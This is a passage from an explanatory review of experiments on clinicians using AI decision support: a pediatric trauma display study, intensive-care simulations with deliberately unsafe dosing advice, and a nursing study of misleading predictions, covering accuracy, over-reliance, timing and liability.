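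The instructions warned participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes but, to avoid biasing them, gave no error rate and no details about how it was developed or tested. A hospital that introduced such a display would presumably tell its staff more, and the staff would also learn from experience. Participants had only six vignettes to decide how far to trust the recommendations.

A more important limit is that the planted errors were all in the recommendations, while the synthesis always reported the findings correctly. The trauma experiment therefore can't test the prediction that a wrong recommendation does more damage than a wrong synthesis. It tests the narrower question of whether clinicians follow a wrong recommendation when accurate data are on the same screen. In the icing experiment, both the status display and the command display were sometimes wrong, so Sarter and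 Schroeder could compare the harm from each.

### Participants, decisions and analysis

Thirty-five clinicians from six US hospital systems completed the experiment: 20 from surgery, ten from emergency medicine and five from critical care. All were certified in Advanced Trauma Life Support, a standard course, and 22 were still in training as residents or fellows. One critical care physician had trouble viewing two of the videos, so the researchers excluded that person's decisions but kept the answers to the closing questions. The analysis included two decisions per case from each of the other 34 participants, across 12 cases.

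| Condition | Cases per participant | Decisions per participant | Decisions by all 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 3 | 6 | 204 |
| AI information synthesis | 3 | 6 | 204 |
| Synthesis with recommendation | 6 | 12 | 408 |
| Total | 12 | 24 | 816 |

Every participant worked under all three conditions. In a study this small, that is much better than giving each person a single condition, because the participants ranged from first-year residents to a physician with 39 years of experience, and one group could easily have contained more of the experts. However, working under one condition can affect how a participant performs in the next. A participant who has seen the panel flag a falling blood pressure may watch for it more carefully when the panel is gone, which would make the display look less useful.

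To limit such effects, the researchers randomly divided participants into groups that went through the conditions in different orders. This spreads the effects of practice and tiredness across the conditions, though it can't remove every influence of one display on the next. Mastrianni and colleagues say less about how they matched cases to conditions. If everyone saw the cases in the same sequence, changing the order of the conditions would also have paired each case with different conditions, as a fair comparison requires.

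The researchers analysed accuracy with a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a correct decision. The factors were the type of support, the participant's specialty, whether the participant was in training, the order of conditions, the treatment in question and whether the decision was borderline. The model also accounted for some cases being harder than others. The researchers removed a similar term for differences between participants because it explained none of the variation in accuracy. They then compared the three conditions in pairs, requiring stronger evidence for each difference because making three comparisons raises the risk of a false positive.

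The unequal numbers in the table made one hypothesis easier to support than the other. If clinicians decide correctly 60% of the time without support, a rough calculation that treats all decisions as independent shows that comparing 204 decisions with another 204 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points. Comparing 204 with 408 lowers the detectable difference to about 12 points. A synthesis that raised accuracy by five to eight points would be valuable in a trauma room, but this experiment would probably not have detected it. The test of wrong advice, which compared 102 decisions that came with a wrong recommendation with 306 that came with a right one, was weaker still and could reliably detect only a gap of about 16 points or more.

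The 816 decisions also make the evidence look broader than it is, because they all concern the same 12 children. The analysis allowed for differences in difficulty between cases but assumed that a display helps equally in every case. If a recommendation was very useful for two children and useless for the other ten, the average would not show it, and a new set of 12 cases might produce a different result.

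### Individuals online and teams at the bedside

Because the study was online, the researchers could recruit specialists from several hospitals and show them all the same cases. For an in-person simulation, the clinicians would have had to be in the hospital at a set time, and even the online study recruited only 35. But the online format removed much of what makes a resuscitation difficult. Participants watched a screen without interruptions from colleagues, and they could not examine the child again or ask a nurse to repeat a blood pressure. The display was also beside the video, whereas a leader in a real trauma room has to look away from the patient to read it.

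Zellner, Sarcevic and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2025 experiment, had earlier used an intermediate option, video-guided simulations they called near-live, to study clinicians' reactions to alerts about delays in trauma care. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) calls more generally for realistic studies suited to the clinical setting, and argues that measures such as trust, reliance and task performance miss other ways AI can help clinicians. In the trauma experiment, for example, the measures could not show whether a shared screen helps a team agree on a plan, as some physicians in the design phase had hoped.

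The simulated system also received every finding as soon as the voice mentioned it, which is hard to achieve in real systems. Mastrianni (2024), in *Designing computerized support for identifying and treating patients with life-threatening injuries*, names data entry as a barrier to adoption and devotes one of the dissertation's two aims to capturing the necessary data through a digital checklist, prompts and automatic methods. In a real resuscitation, the panel might be half empty when the leader needs it. The experiment measured what a display can do when its data are complete and on time, which is probably close to the best case for the synthesis.

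The largest departure from practice is that each participant decided alone. At Children's National, a surgeon in training and an emergency physician lead the team together, and senior surgeons or other specialists may join them for the worst injuries. Colleagues might catch a wrong recommendation that one person would accept. They might also find it harder to reject the advice when everybody can see it on the screen. *Beyond Decision Making* (Mastrianni, Kmetz-Cutrone and colleagues, 2025) uses videos of 12 pediatric resuscitations and 27 interviews with team members to describe how control over events shifts within a team during an emergency, which an experiment with individuals can't capture.

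The online study also can't show how often a team would respond to the advice. Participants had to answer a question about each treatment, which gave them a reason to look at the recommendation if they hadn't moved on before it appeared. A busy team doesn't have to answer such questions. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* studied TraumaFlow in 30 real resuscitations, and the teams neither carried out nor discussed 47% of its 74 recommendations. Some of that advice was unsuitable, but the most common omission was a drug that reduces bleeding, which the teams did not give in ten cases where it may have been needed.

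## The pediatric trauma experiment: what clinicians decided

Participants were most accurate when the screen showed both a synthesis and a recommendation. Drexel University reports that they made the correct decision 64.4% of the time in that condition (about 263 of 408 decisions), 56.3% with the synthesis alone (about 115 of 204) and 55.8% with no AI support (about 114 of 204). By these counts, participants made only one more correct decision with the synthesis alone than with no AI support.

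All these scores are low, since guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. The researchers had chosen hard cases. The odds of a correct answer were almost six times as high for ordinary decisions as for borderline ones, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that participants got only about half of the borderline decisions right.

### Three comparisons

Mastrianni and colleagues drew their conclusions from odds ratios adjusted for case difficulty, not from the raw percentages. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the displays had no effect. The researchers counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05.

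| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis against no AI support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Synthesis with recommendation against no AI support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Synthesis with recommendation against synthesis alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

Only the comparison between the full display and no AI support was statistically significant. The results did not support the hypothesis that a synthesis alone would help, but the interval extends to 1.98, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

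The last row compares the two displays directly, and its interval includes 1, so the experiment does not establish that recommendations add anything to a synthesis. The full display did better than no AI support and the synthesis did not, but comparing each display with a third condition does not show that one is better than the other. The data are compatible with recommendations doubling the odds of a correct decision or having no effect.

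The main result also depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The raw counts give odds ratios of 1.02, 1.43 and 1.40, in the order of the table. The adjustment raises the first to 1.26, most likely because the cases without AI support happened to be easier and the model corrected for this. Odds ratios tend to move away from 1 when a model separates easy decisions from hard ones, but that cannot turn 1.02 into 1.26. Differences between participants cannot explain the change either, because everyone worked under all three conditions in the same proportions. The correction is legitimate, but without it the odds ratio for the full display compared with no AI support has an interval from about 1.02 to 2.02, and the advantage would not meet the researchers' stricter standard for multiple comparisons.

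The researchers expected the displays to matter most for borderline decisions, so they repeated the analysis on those 510 decisions alone. The odds ratio for the full display against no AI support rose to 2.23 (1.29 to 3.87), and neither of the other comparisons was significant. The same decisions make up most of the main analysis, so this result does not independently confirm it. The result is also a little puzzling, because the recommendations for borderline decisions were right only 50% to 67% of the time. Advice of that quality could produce a large benefit only if participants followed it often and selectively, but they seldom followed it.

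Some differences were unrelated to the displays. Participants did better on neurosurgery decisions than on transfusion decisions (odds ratio 1.74), and critical care physicians did better than emergency physicians (odds ratio 2.22), though the analysis included only four critical care physicians. Clinicians in training did not differ clearly from the rest.

The researchers found no difference between the conditions in the time participants took to give a first or a final answer. They conclude that the gain in accuracy did not require extra time. But the experiment was unlikely to detect a time saving, because the voiceover delivered the findings at a fixed pace and the recommendation came only at the end.

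Participants often decided early, giving about half of all first answers before they heard any findings from the hospital examination. They had answered 44 of the 408 transfusion questions by the time the voiceover had described how the child was injured. They later changed their answers in 89 of the 816 decisions and ran out of time in only eight.

### Answers settled before the advice appeared

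Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the recommendations helped by challenging initial decisions that participants had made on limited information. If so, the benefit should appear mainly in answers that participants settled on after the recommendation appeared. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct, grouped by when participants settled on them.

| Final answer settled | No AI support | Synthesis | Synthesis with recommendation |
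|---|---|---|---|
| During the voiceover | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| After the voiceover | 55% | 65% | 68% |

The two AI displays were identical until the voiceover ended, so the content of the recommendations cannot have affected the answers that participants settled during it. Those answers were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% of the time with the synthesis alone. This gap of nine percentage points is about as large as the overall gap between the two displays. For answers settled after the voiceover, when the displays did differ, the gap was three points.

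In the recommendation condition, participants settled about 330 of the 408 decisions before the advice appeared, too early for it to affect them. In 134 of these, they had already moved on to the next case and never saw the advice. That happened in 103 of the 306 decisions with right advice and 31 of the 102 with wrong advice. Drexel University's overall figure and the paper's counts together imply that participants got about 71% of these 134 decisions right, compared with 61% of the decisions for which they saw a recommendation.

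Participants made about 35 more correct decisions in the recommendation condition than they would have at their accuracy without AI support. Roughly three-quarters of those 35 came from answers they had settled on before seeing any advice.

Chance could explain much of this. If participants settled about 150 of the 204 synthesis-only answers during the voiceover, the interval around the nine-point gap runs from just below zero to about 18 points. Accounting for the small number of cases would widen the interval further.

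Case mix is a less convincing explanation, because adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the odds ratio between the two AI displays and increased the advantage of the full display over no AI support. But the percentages for early and late answers are unadjusted, so an uneven mix of cases could still have distorted them.

Selection is harder to dismiss. Participants who knew that advice was coming may have put off their hardest decisions until they saw it. Their early answers would then have been more accurate because they were mostly on easy cases. The 68% for late answers would be more impressive than it looks, and the researchers' interpretation could be right. But if many participants had waited, final answers should have come later in the recommendation condition, and the researchers found no clear sign that they did. Selection probably does explain why participants did so well when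 they moved on early, since people tend to move on when they are sure and the case is easy.

Participants may also have thought harder from the start because they expected to see a recommendation that would either match their decision or differ from it. They also saw more cases in this condition, so they had more practice with the panel. A further condition, in which clinicians expected a recommendation but did not receive one, could show whether expectation alone makes a difference.

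### Changes of mind after right and wrong advice

The most direct evidence about the advice comes from the 274 decisions for which participants saw it. They had already answered in 215 of these, so it is possible to count how often they changed their answers.

| Recommendation | Answer already given | Decisions | Changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 66 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 91 | 3 |
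| Wrong | Right | 31 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 27 | 1 |

The figure of 3 in the second row is an inference. The preprint counts 69 wrong answers after right advice, but the two groups it lists, 51 wrong answers that participants had already given and 15 switches to a wrong answer, add up to only 66. Its parallel sentences about other outcomes list three groups. Most likely a phrase is missing here, and participants switched to a wrong answer in 3 decisions and gave a wrong first answer in 15. If all 15 were switches, participants would have abandoned a correct answer 15 times just after the display had agreed with it, which is hard to believe.

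On this reading, participants changed 17 of the 97 answers that the advice contradicted (18%) and 4 of the 118 that it agreed with (3%), so the recommendations did influence some decisions. The influence seems to have been mostly good, because participants corrected 15 of the 66 contradicted answers that were wrong (23%) and gave up only 2 of the 31 that were right (6%). Perhaps they could tell good advice from bad by checking it against the data on the same screen. But these counts are small. The intervals are about 13% to 35% for wrong answers corrected and about 1% to 21% for right answers given up, so the true rates could be the same.

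The switches produced a net gain of 11 correct decisions out of 408, or just under 3 percentage points, while the full display's advantage over no AI support was almost 9 points. In another 56 decisions, participants first answered only after the recommendation appeared. They were right in 29 of the 44 cases where the advice was right and in 6 of the 12 where it was wrong. The recommendation may have improved some of these answers too, but probably not enough to explain the rest of the full display's advantage.

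The experiment found little over-reliance. Participants saw wrong advice in 71 decisions and gave a wrong final answer in 34. They had already given 26 of those answers before the advice appeared, so the display could not have been the source. At most eight cases were therefore over-reliance. In two, participants switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice, and in six they gave their first answer after seeing it. Under-reliance was more common, since participants kept 51 wrong answers after correct advice contradicted them.

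Wrong advice can also do harm by reassuring clinicians who would otherwise have reconsidered a wrong answer, and this harm doesn't show up in a count of changed answers. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of pathology, calls this false confirmation and suggests that time pressure may increase it. In the trauma experiment, participants kept 26 of the 27 wrong answers that matched the wrong advice they received. But they seldom changed their answers under any condition, so it is impossible to tell whether the matching advice made a difference.

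In their own test, the researchers found no clear difference in decision accuracy between cases with right and wrong recommendations (p = 0.47). This result does not show that wrong advice is harmless, because the test included the 134 decisions for which participants never saw the advice. It also does not contradict the icing experiment, because those pilots had the wrong information while they were deciding what to do, whereas most of the clinicians had already decided.

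### Cognitive forcing and the timing of advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design feature that makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer, for example by holding back an AI system's advice until they have given their own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features reduced over-reliance on the advice more than explaining it did. But people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The features helped most among people who enjoy mental effort.

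Mastrianni and colleagues, including Gajos, argue that the late recommendations often served as cognitive forcing functions. One emergency physician in the experiment found disagreement useful even when the AI system was wrong, "because it forces me to stop and think." The term fits only loosely, because participants didn't have to answer before the advice appeared, and in a third of the decisions they left before seeing it.

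Whether clinicians see advice before or after making their own decision matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer or figure one sees. The anchor can be the advice or the clinician's own decision, whichever comes first. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people in a hurry stop sooner, so time pressure should increase reliance on advice shown before the decision and reduce reliance on advice shown after it.

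Experiments with people who were not clinicians support both predictions. Mastrianni and colleagues cite Rastogi and others, who found that people shown an AI prediction at the start of a task moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) studied advice that came after a first answer. Participants generally kept that answer, but were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. The trauma clinicians had only 30 seconds after the voiceover, which may help explain why they corrected so few wrong answers.

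*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared early and late advice directly. The 316 online participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules to each alien's symptoms. Some saw a recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it after giving a first answer, some had a mixture of the two and some had no AI. About half worked with on-screen timers that allowed 60 seconds per alien but did not cut anyone off. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A second-best choice earned half a point. Over-reliance in the table means the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that participants accepted.

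| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without timers** | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| Advice before answering | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| **With timers** | | | |
| No AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice before answering | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

With timers, people who saw the advice first answered 14 seconds faster than those who saw it later and were about as accurate, but they accepted more bad advice. Their over-reliance rose from 41% without time pressure to 59% with it, which supports the FDA's claim that urgency makes automation bias worse. An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which the same people worked with and without timers, did not find a clear increase. But people who had already worked with timers kept up the fast pace without them,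 which would have hidden a difference.

These results may not carry over to a trauma room. The puzzles required no prior knowledge and had no serious consequences, and every participant had all the information from the start. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that early advice in a resuscitation can stop a team from preparing the wrong treatment. But early advice is likely to be less accurate than later advice, which often comes after clinicians have made up their minds.

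A short formula shows how to weigh accuracy against use. Suppose clinicians answer a yes-or-no question with accuracy *u*, the advice has accuracy *a*, and clinicians follow a fraction *f* of the recommendations that contradict them. Each time they do so, they either correct a mistake or make one. The share of cases in which only the advice is right, minus the share in which only the clinician is right, always equals a − u. So if clinicians are equally willing to follow right and wrong advice,

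gain in accuracy = f × (a − u)

In this example, *u* is 0.56, the unaided accuracy in the trauma experiment, and the other numbers are invented. Late advice that is right 90% of the time and changes a clinician's mind in 15% of disagreements adds 0.15 × 0.34, or about 5 percentage points. Early advice that is right only 70% of the time but that clinicians follow in half of disagreements adds 0.50 × 0.14, or 7 points. If the early advice is right only 60% of the time, the gain falls to 2 points, and below 56% the advice lowers accuracy. More accurate advice can therefore be less useful if it comes too late, but making advice more persuasive doesn't help when it is no more accurate than the clinicians.

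Using the trauma experiment's own figures, *a* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.18, the gain among participants who saw the advice is about 3 points. That is close to the gain from the switches, and again well below the 9-point difference between the full display and no AI support.

The best timing may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who relied too much on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Under time pressure, late advice raised this group's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, while the others did about as well with early advice as with late advice and answered faster. In a later project, Buçinca and colleagues used machine learning to choose the type of support according to how people handle advice. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a 2026 press release, reports that this worked better than other current types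 of support in online experiments with more than 1,000 participants. No participants in these experiments were treating patients, and a trauma display would also have to suit a whole team.

Mastrianni and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a display could estimate how likely a missing finding is to change the recommendation, how long it would take to get and how the patient might change in the meantime. A team leader deciding whether to wait for a brain scan before neurosurgery could use all three estimates. The researchers did not test this idea.

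### Divided opinions

After the 12 cases, the researchers asked all 35 participants how they had used the displays. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, often as a check on a decision they had already made. Twelve said they had ignored them. Those who considered the advice disagreed about whether it was helpful when it differed from their own judgment. One surgeon called the difference "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing, and an emergency physician was not always sure that the changes it prompted were correct.

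Clinicians who ignored the advice often thought it lacked nuance, or distrusted it because they did not know how the developers had trained the system. The same surgeon asked, "Whose recommendations is it using?" and said that knowing how colleagues had trained was a reason to trust them. Few physicians in the design survey had wanted information about a system's training. People may not think to ask for it until the system's advice differs from their own judgment, or the two groups may have differed because they worked in different specialties.

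Participants ranked both AI displays above no AI support for effectiveness, though the result for the synthesis was borderline significant. They preferred the full display to no AI support overall, but the rankings did not clearly separate the two AI displays. Participants viewed the synthesis favourably even though accuracy was almost the same with and without it. They said it helped them keep track of spoken findings, notice abnormal values and check their reasoning. It may have made the work easier without changing the decisions, which could still be useful in a noisy room.

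The clinicians also worried less about the synthesis than about the recommendations. One surgical resident described it as "pretty objective", but another pointed out that it could emphasize the wrong finding or play down missing information. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that clinicians may check a synthesis less critically than a recommendation. Their experiment could not test this because its synthesis contained no errors.

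### Fear of liability

Participants worried that rejecting a recommendation could cause distrust within the team or lead to legal trouble. A surgical resident thought junior doctors might find this especially hard, and said, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says." Another resident disagreed, saying that doctors already learn to weigh test results against their own judgement. The experiment put little of this pressure on participants, so clinicians might follow recommendations, including wrong ones, more often in practice.

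Research with mock juries suggests that the legal worry is reasonable. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study of simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged and the patient suffered permanent brain damage, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the plaintiff. When a radiologist missed a lung cancer that an AI system had detected and the patient died, 78.7% did. Jurors sided with the plaintiff less often when the AI system had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim does not give those percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

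The comparison with radiology is limited because a scan remains available for experts to examine later, while a trauma leader acts on spoken findings that may leave little trace. A jury might also forgive a doctor's mistake if the doctor had to decide within a minute. But a stored recommendation might become the clearest record of what the team could have done.

Both court cases concern doctors who rejected AI findings that turned out to be right. A doctor who correctly overrules a bad recommendation is unlikely to be sued, because no patient was injured. If doctors hear mainly about the lawsuits, they have a reason to follow advice they doubt. In the trauma room, they might follow an on-screen recommendation to give blood to a child who does not need it. Bernstein is similarly concerned that radiologists may order unnecessary scans and examinations to protect themselves.

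Fewer mock jurors ruled against the doctor when they knew the AI system's error rate. Clinicians need the same information to decide how much to trust the system's advice. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to disclose performance data and carry insurance. Mastrianni and colleagues propose that hospitals set out in advance who has authority to overrule a display and what legal protection each team member has.

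Bernstein's group also found that double-checking an AI system's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk. A radiologist can sometimes reread a scan or ask a colleague to do so, but a trauma leader who sees an unexpected recommendation to transfuse may only have time to recheck the patient's blood pressure.

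## Intensive-care simulations with unsafe or misleading advice

The trauma experiment found little over-reliance, but participants never saw about a third of the wrong advice. Two studies of acutely ill patients outside the emergency department tested bad advice more directly. Intensive-care physicians in London rejected most of it, while nursing students and nurses in Ohio were strongly swayed by it. The studies also differed in what the AI system told participants and when they saw its output.

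### Prescribing for a mannequin

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) fully describes the London study, which Festor led. The researchers recruited 38 physicians to a simulated intensive-care ward at Imperial College London. The simulated patients had sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail. Physicians support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment starves the organs of blood, while too much can overload the body with fluid or raise blood pressure dangerously. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, and the physicians' initial doses varied widely even when they had identical information.

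Each physician entered a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a bedside nurse, played by a researcher. After assessing the patient, the physician prescribed doses of fluid and noradrenaline (a vasopressor) for the next hour and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. A large screen then showed the AI system's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation. The physician prescribed both doses again and said again whether they wanted senior help. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This last question distinguishes doses the physician thought harmful from those they merely disagreed with.

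Every physician treated six patients, four with safe AI advice and two with unsafe advice. The AI was simulated, but the researchers told the physicians this only afterwards. Beforehand, they said that the system had done well on past patients' records and that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. The advice for the first patient was always safe, so that the physicians had some reason to trust the system before it gave unsafe advice.

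### How the researchers defined "unsafe"

There was no agreed best dose, so the researchers could not score each prescription as right or wrong. They defined unsafe advice as extreme underdosing or overdosing. This definition builds on earlier work by Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022). *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* defined four hazards to check an earlier AI system for sepsis, and counted how often the same hazards occurred in clinicians' decisions in a large database of intensive-care records.

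| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Share of such records in which clinicians did this |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure (below 55) | No vasopressor and almost no fluid (20 ml an hour or less) | 54% |
| High blood pressure (above 95) | Maximum vasopressor dose (above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute) | 2.5% |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 54% |
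| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose (above 240 ml an hour) | 37% |

The pressures are averages over the heartbeat, in mmHg, so they are lower than the systolic readings that people usually quote.

The last column shows that an "unsafe" decision is not always a mistake. Clinicians left very low blood pressure almost untreated in more than half of the records where it occurred. Festor, Jia and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have tolerated it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The records also leave out some of what the clinicians knew.

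The researchers chose unsafe advice that most specialists would reject. For one patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure, the unsafe advice was to increase the vasopressor dramatically. When other intensive-care doctors tested the cases beforehand, they agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. This agreement makes the labels credible, but such clear-cut cases also make the test easier, because a physician who knows the usual range can see that a dose is far outside it without working out the right one. A trauma team that gets a recommendation to transfuse can't check it this way, because the answer is yes or no and neither is obviously wrong.

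### Advice that physicians stopped, referred or let through

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They would therefore have let about 13 unsafe recommendations go ahead. If we also count requests for a senior opinion, they stopped or referred 92% of the unsafe recommendations, which leaves about six.

The paper's abstract compares this 92% with 29% for safe advice, but the 29% leaves out referrals. Physicians asked for senior help after 36% of safe recommendations, so with referrals included, the figure for safe advice must be between 36% and 65%. Physicians could tell unsafe advice from safe advice, but less well than the abstract implies.

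Counting a referral as a success also assumes that the senior colleague would have stopped the unsafe advice. That is likely but not certain, since the senior physicians in the study failed to stop about one in six unsafe recommendations. The unsafe advice also accounts for only some of the requests for help, since physicians wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice.

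Experience affected how physicians dealt with unsafe advice more than how often they caught it. Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of the unsafe advice and senior physicians stopped 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and the seniors in 28%. With referrals included, the juniors caught 94% and the seniors 91%. The juniors' result depends on having someone to ask, and finding someone is harder in a small emergency department at night.

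A safe dose is one that avoids an obvious hazard, and physicians may have had good grounds for preferring another dose when they stopped 29% of the safe advice. It would therefore be wrong to interpret those stops as under-reliance.

### Doses that moved toward advice physicians rejected

A physician can refuse a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases. The average change in fluid was smaller after unsafe advice than after safe advice (40 versus 80 ml an hour), but the average change in the vasopressor, the more potent drug, was much larger (0.08 versus 0.01 micrograms per kg per minute).

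To compare shifts of different sizes, the researchers calculated how far each physician moved toward the advice:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence of 0 means the physician ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician first prescribes 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor, the system recommends 0.60 and the physician settles on 0.20. The influence is 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. This physician would truthfully say they rejected the advice, even though they doubled their original dose after seeing it.

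Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice. This is less reassuring than the 83%, because moving the same fraction of the way toward a more extreme dose changes the patient's treatment more. However, the physicians stayed well short of the unsafe doses. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data and found that their final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms away from the unsafe recommendation. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected some of these doses.

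Moving partway toward poor advice can improve physicians' decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a real AI model with 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians chose treatments for complex sepsis cases from a grid of fluid and vasopressor options, each rated in advance by five experts. Without advice, physicians chose one of the best-rated options 47.1% of the time. Those who saw the model's single recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, although always following it would have led to a best-rated choice only 31.8% of the time.

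These physicians over-relied on the model to some extent. They chose exactly what it recommended in 26.8% of decisions, whereas unaided physicians chose those options only 8.0% of the time, and the increase was much the same for good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a neighbouring option, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These neighbouring choices were among the best options far more often than choices further away. One physician said the advice prompted more thought because it "felt like someone else was watching over me". Adjusting advice in this way works only when the best treatment is close to the recommended one. If the model recommends a large overdose, even a small move toward that dose makes the treatment worse.

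This experiment shows that physicians can do much better than the advice they receive, but not that the recommendation improved care, because the gain over unaided decisions was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Less directive advice did not protect physicians more, although the researchers had expected it to. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose a best-rated treatment 47.9% of the time, and those who saw only options to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation.

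### A nurse who argued with the physician

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases in London, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind after they had said whether they would stop the advice. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe advice but then accepted it.

Two people out of 38 is about 5%, but in a sample this small the true share could be from roughly 1% to 17%. The social pressure was also mild, because the nurse was following a script and could not answer a physician's reasons, and nurses are usually not physicians' superiors. The study did not test pressure from a senior colleague, or whether a colleague would notice the error first.

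### Where the physicians looked

Eye tracking can show what people do between receiving advice and acting on it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-rays, points out that a final decision can't show whether someone went back to the original evidence. The London physicians wore glasses with three cameras, one filming the view ahead and two filming their pupils. Software combined the images to estimate where each physician was looking. The researchers then counted *fixations*, moments when the eyes rest on one place, on the chart, the monitor, the mannequin and the AI screen.

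The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 it drew when the advice was safe. Most of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but this difference was not significant. The physicians also did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice, although they might have done so if they were trying to find out what had caused the system's error.

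The explanations therefore don't seem to have alerted the physicians, but the evidence is weak. Only 19 of the 38 physicians had usable recordings, and just six of those were senior. Nagendran and colleagues calculate that they had too few participants to detect a real difference in attention to the explanations. They also showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so a physician who studied them more closely might have learned little about why a particular dose was wrong.

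The physicians may also not have rechecked because they didn't need to. They had examined the patient only minutes earlier, and nobody needs to reread the chart to reject a vasopressor overdose for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Not rechecking would be more worrying if the error were subtler.

The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but eye tracking showed that their ratings of the four types had no relation to how much they had looked at each one. Asking staff whether explanations help therefore would not show whether they read them. Eye tracking also has limits, because a long look may mean disbelief, confusion or careful study. The physicians blinked 12 times a minute when looking at the patient, chart and monitor, and 24 times a minute when looking at the AI screen. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so frequent looking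 at the AI screen may not have meant close attention.

### Nurses' concern and the AI system's predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University studied an earlier decision, how worried to be about a patient. Their work first appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, and they explain it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as though monitoring the patients remotely and rated their concern from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Good performance meant rating concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the rest.

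All participants saw each patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. The researchers varied what the AI system added: nothing, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. Annotations alone are a form of AI information synthesis. The prediction goes further by interpreting the data, but it does not name a treatment, so it is not an AI recommendation.

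When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages express the change in concern as a share of the gap between participants' unaided ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients. For example, if unaided nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 4 for other patients, the gap is 3 points. A 60% improvement would then raise concern for an emergency patient by 1.8 points, to 8.8. A 100% decline would lower it by 3 points, to 4, the nurses' usual rating for a non-emergency patient.

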